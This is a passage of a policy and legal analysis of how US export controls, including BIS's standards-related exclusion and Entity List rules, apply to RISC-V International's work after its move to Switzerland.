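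Such counts show who can vote on a specification but not who wrote it. Engineers draft specifications in task groups, and under RISC-V International's *Participation and Voting Rights* each organisation has one vote in a working group. A company that sends several good engineers may shape an extension more than a company that pays for a board seat but rarely takes part.

Nationality is also a poor guide to a company's interests. SiFive counts as American, but RISC-V International's *Investment firm Chengwei Capital to join the RISC-V Board of Directors* (2021) describes Chengwei, a Shanghai investor, as a significant SiFive shareholder. The board's vice-chair is the technology chief of MIPS, an American processor firm that was deepening its RISC-V ties with China in October 2026, according to DIGITIMES (2026).

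The critics' case would be much stronger if they could point to an extension that Chinese members had pushed through or blocked against American wishes, but neither the 2023 letter nor Warner's contains such an example. The licence requirement that Gallagher proposed would have put American members' votes at risk without affecting those of Chinese members.

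## What the move changed under US export law

Andrew Updegrove, an American lawyer who works for standards groups, told Reuters in November 2019 that US limits on transferring US-origin technology to Chinese companies would apply wherever the Foundation had its headquarters, according to Prothom Alo. CSET seems to contradict this, writing in 2024 that the move "severely limits" the government's options because BIS cannot restrict what an organisation outside the United States publishes or which Chinese companies take part in it. CSET sees restricting American firms as the only clear option left. CSIS reached the same conclusion in 2025, but it cited CSET's article, so it adds little independent support.

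Updegrove was talking about technology, and CSET mainly about the organisation. Both can be right, because US export law treats technology, people and organisations differently.

### What US law can reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the EAR to all items in the United States and all US-origin items "wherever located", apart from exclusions such as published information. An American company's unpublished technical knowledge therefore stays under the EAR after a Swiss association receives it. Foreign organisations must also obey the limits on dealing with Entity List companies, according to *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The association could break US rules by passing such knowledge to Huawei, so Updegrove was right on this point.

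The EAR also apply to some foreign-made chips. A factory outside the United States may need a US licence to make a processor for Huawei if the factory uses certain American software or equipment. This is true whether or not the processor uses RISC-V, and wherever RISC-V International is based.

The rules for people are much narrower. Part 734 covers certain activities of US persons anywhere in the world, such as helping to develop nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, and supporting some military-intelligence users. CSET notes that the chip controls of October 2022 also covered US persons who service chipmaking equipment in China. Part 734 does not list work on an open standard, and BIS would probably need a new rule to restrict such work as such.

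The move changed the organisation's own position under US export law. As a Delaware corporation, the Foundation was a US person, so a new rule for US persons would have bound it directly. The Swiss association is not a US person, but its first seven directors all were, and its main contractor is American. CSET's premise that the association "operates outside the United States" is true of its legal seat but much less true of its daily work.

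A Swiss seat does not protect the association from every measure against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue orders that bind foreign persons. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes that the export-control statute also authorises a list of foreign persons that the government considers a threat. In principle, BIS could put the association on the Entity List, though nobody seems to have proposed this.

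Ron Oleynik, a trade lawyer at Holland & Knight, said in The China Project's *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech would be hard* that Washington could also try sanctions. He said sanctions prevent transactions with particular persons, whereas export controls stop particular technologies from leaving the country.

### Two engineers in one working group

Suppose an engineer from a California chip company and one from Huawei join the same RISC-V working group in late 2019, when the Foundation is still a Delaware corporation. The group is drafting a new set of instructions.

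The published specification is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so a Huawei engineer could download it both before and after the move. There is no serious dispute about this.

The American engineer then explains, in a members-only call, an unpublished technique that her company uses. She is disclosing US-origin technology to a listed company. *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei* (2019), by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, advised against such disclosures even if the group planned to publish the result later. Under that advice, she could listen to anything the Huawei engineer said but could not answer questions about US technology. The advisory opinion that BIS issued that August seemed more permissive about drafts meant for publication, but did not make clear whether closed discussions were allowed.

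Moving the Foundation to Zürich does not change her position, because she is still sending American technology from California to Huawei. If she sends a draft to the association and its staff forward it to Huawei, the association may also need a licence.

The rules are less clear for a draft that engineers from several countries write together. Under Part 734, foreign technology mixed with controlled US technology can generally go to China without a licence if the American part makes up no more than 25 percent of the value. Anyone relying on this exception must first file a report with BIS. The exception was designed for things with a price, and one engineer's paragraph in a draft is hard to value. Such a draft could also come under the EAR simply because it is on a server in the United States, and Americans still handled most of the association's work after the move.

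The organisation itself decides whether to admit Huawei. Gesmer Updegrove advised that US-based groups could have Huawei as a member, provided that membership did not give it information that required a licence. Both the Delaware Foundation and the Swiss association could therefore keep Huawei. The move would have made a difference only if the US government had banned all work with Huawei. The Foundation would have had to obey the ban, while the association could have kept Huawei and left its American members to deal with the ban.

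The other decision is whether to publish the finished standard. Under the existing rules, BIS could not have stopped even a Delaware foundation from publishing an ordinary processor specification, because putting information on a public website takes it out of the EAR. CSET nevertheless counts publication among the things BIS cannot restrict because the association is abroad. Oleynik said that restricting RISC-V "goes against the entire U.S. export control regime", which generally does not control open, royalty-free technology. The move protects publication only against a future rule that departs from this principle.

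### How BIS changed the rules for standards work

BIS dealt with much of the problem itself, beginning three months after the association entered the Zürich register. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) took effect on 18 June 2020 and replaced the advisory opinion. It let companies disclose some technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence when they were helping to develop or revise a standard. The technology had to be in one of two lightly controlled groups:

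- "EAR99", which means that it falls under the EAR but is not on the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of more sensitive items;
- items on that list that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

The U.S. Department of Commerce explained that companies could again disclose to Huawei without a licence, for standards work, anything that had not needed one before Huawei was listed.

The rule applied only in a "standards organization", which BIS defined using the government's definition of a voluntary consensus standards body. A consortium that sold board seats could not be sure it qualified. Updegrove argued that the rule left many standards groups and US companies "caught in the crossfire", according to Mackrell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Clears Huawei for Standards Development*. In draft comments, he asked the department to extend the rule to every company on the Entity List.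 Under the 2020 rule, an American engineer could speak on a call with Huawei without a licence, but might need one if another listed company was also on the call.

In September 2022, BIS broadened the permission further by dropping the definition of a standards organisation and looking instead at whether the activity was standards work. It also added some software and encryption technology to what the permission covered, and extended it from Huawei to all companies listed under the same section of the EAR. A new condition required participants to intend to publish the standard. The permission still excluded companies restricted under other sections, and BIS had added more than 400 of these to the Entity List since June 2020. One commenter told BIS that its lawyers would not let it attend any meeting where listed companies might be present.

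In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) took much of this work out of the EAR altogether. Before, a company had permission to disclose regulated technology to certain listed companies. Now the technology is not subject to the EAR at all when a disclosure meets three conditions:

- The disclosure is for a "standards-related activity", which includes drafting, revising and interpreting a standard, and testing whether products comply with it.
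- The technology or software is EAR99, or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or in one of a few specified categories, most of them to do with encryption.
- The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

None of these conditions concerns the location of the standards body. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* likewise explains that the test concerns the nature of the activity rather than the body. As RISC-V International's contractor, the Linux Foundation has an interest in a broad reading, but the text supports that reading here. The exclusion would still have covered the American engineer's disclosure if the RISC-V Foundation had stayed in Delaware.

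She would meet the first and third conditions easily, since RISC-V International publishes its specifications. The Linux Foundation suggests recording the intention to publish, for example in meeting minutes. She would need to take more care with the second condition. According to CSET, US controls do not cover chip architectures "except in narrow circumstances", so a proposal for a new instruction would probably pass. If she also explained how her company builds fast circuits for that instruction, she might disclose technology that BIS controls for national-security reasons, and would then need a licence.

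### Whether the 2024 rule still stands

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 2024 rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once while the agency invites comments. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version. Its *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* shows that an October 2024 amendment widened the exclusion to cover some satellite and spacecraft technology. Part 734 still contained the exclusion on 17 August 2026.

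The rule on remote access to AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 also amended Part 734. But the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres, chip exports and chip manufacturing, and mentions no change to standards work, so the exclusion appears to be in force as of December 2026.

The exclusion is less secure than a statute, though, because export-control rules are exempt from the usual requirement of advance notice and public comment. BIS could narrow the exclusion as quickly as it introduced it.

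Another pending change would affect disclosures that fall outside the exclusion. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the rule, currently until 10 January 2027. If it takes effect, American participants will have to check the ownership of more fellow members.

### How much of the 2019 risk remained

The table compares the rules of late 2019 with those in force since July 2024.

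| Situation | Late 2019 | Since July 2024 | Effect of the Swiss seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei downloads a published specification | No licence | No licence | None |
| An American discloses unpublished, lightly controlled technology for a standard meant for publication | Unclear in closed meetings | No licence | None |
| An American discloses unpublished technology controlled for national-security reasons | Licence | Licence | None |
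| The organisation admits Huawei without giving it controlled technology | No licence | No licence | None now, but some protection against a future rule |

The second row covers most of what worried standards groups in 2019. BIS removed most of that risk in stages between 2020 and 2024. The move did not directly contribute to this, but departures like the Foundation's may have helped persuade BIS. In 2024 it wrote that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as "a less than ideal place" for meetings, though it did not mention RISC-V.

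BIS also acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because they were unsure of the rules. American companies would have had the same doubts about what their engineers were allowed to say at a meeting run from Zürich, although the move could reassure Chinese and European members that the organisation would not have to expel them.

This casts doubt on CSIS's claim that the organisation moved to avoid breaching US sanctions. The Foundation's directors may have feared such breaches, as other standards groups did. But moving was a poor way to avoid them, because the rules on US-origin technology also applied in Switzerland, as Updegrove had pointed out before the move was complete.

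The public statements do not support CSIS's explanation either, since Redmond called the move insurance against future restrictions and the organisation denied circumventing existing ones. Elsewhere in the same article, CSIS instead says the organisation moved so that universities, governments and companies outside the United States could use and develop the technology, which is close to what Redmond said. The organisation may still have feared breaking existing law, since it would have had good reason not to say so. But Redmond's explanation fits the law better, because being based in Switzerland offers some protection against future rules and very little against existing ones.

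### Restricting American participants

A future rule would most likely apply to Americans, as the lawmakers proposed in 2023. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer who served in the Commerce Department under President Obama, told Reuters that regulating the open discussion of technology is rarer than regulating physical products but not impossible. In the report carried by The Standard, he added that existing rules on chip exports could help provide a legal framework. Oleynik is more sceptical. He objects that such a rule would go against the system's principles, but he does not argue that the government lacks the power to write one.

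After the move, BIS could still require American companies to get a licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations, and could withdraw the standards exclusion for that work. Under such a rule, a Delaware foundation might have had to exclude its Chinese members or apply for a licence to keep them. With the association in Zürich, the Chinese members could stay, and the American members would probably have to apply for licences or leave.

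CSET doubts that this would be worthwhile. It expects work on the standard would continue without American firms, and considers it unclear whether Chinese chip design would slow much. American start-ups might move abroad or incorporate there from the beginning. Larger firms might go back to a proprietary ISA that suits them less well, which could leave them less competitive with Chinese designers. CSET also expects the United States would lose influence over RISC-V and over technical standards more generally.

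CSET did not quantify any of these harms, and the prediction about start-ups is hard to test in advance. The loss of influence has a precedent in the Huawei controls of 2019, which CSET says forced US firms out of important telecoms standards bodies. BIS describes a milder effect, in which companies stopped sharing information, but it too concluded that American leadership was at risk. The 2019 controls were not aimed at standards work, so a rule that deliberately restricted it would probably drive more companies away.

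Kevin Krewell, an analyst at TIRIAS Research, told The China Project that the US government could stop SiFive from licensing its high-performance processor cores to China. This narrower measure would not involve the association. SiFive would lose sales, but American engineers could keep helping to write the standard.
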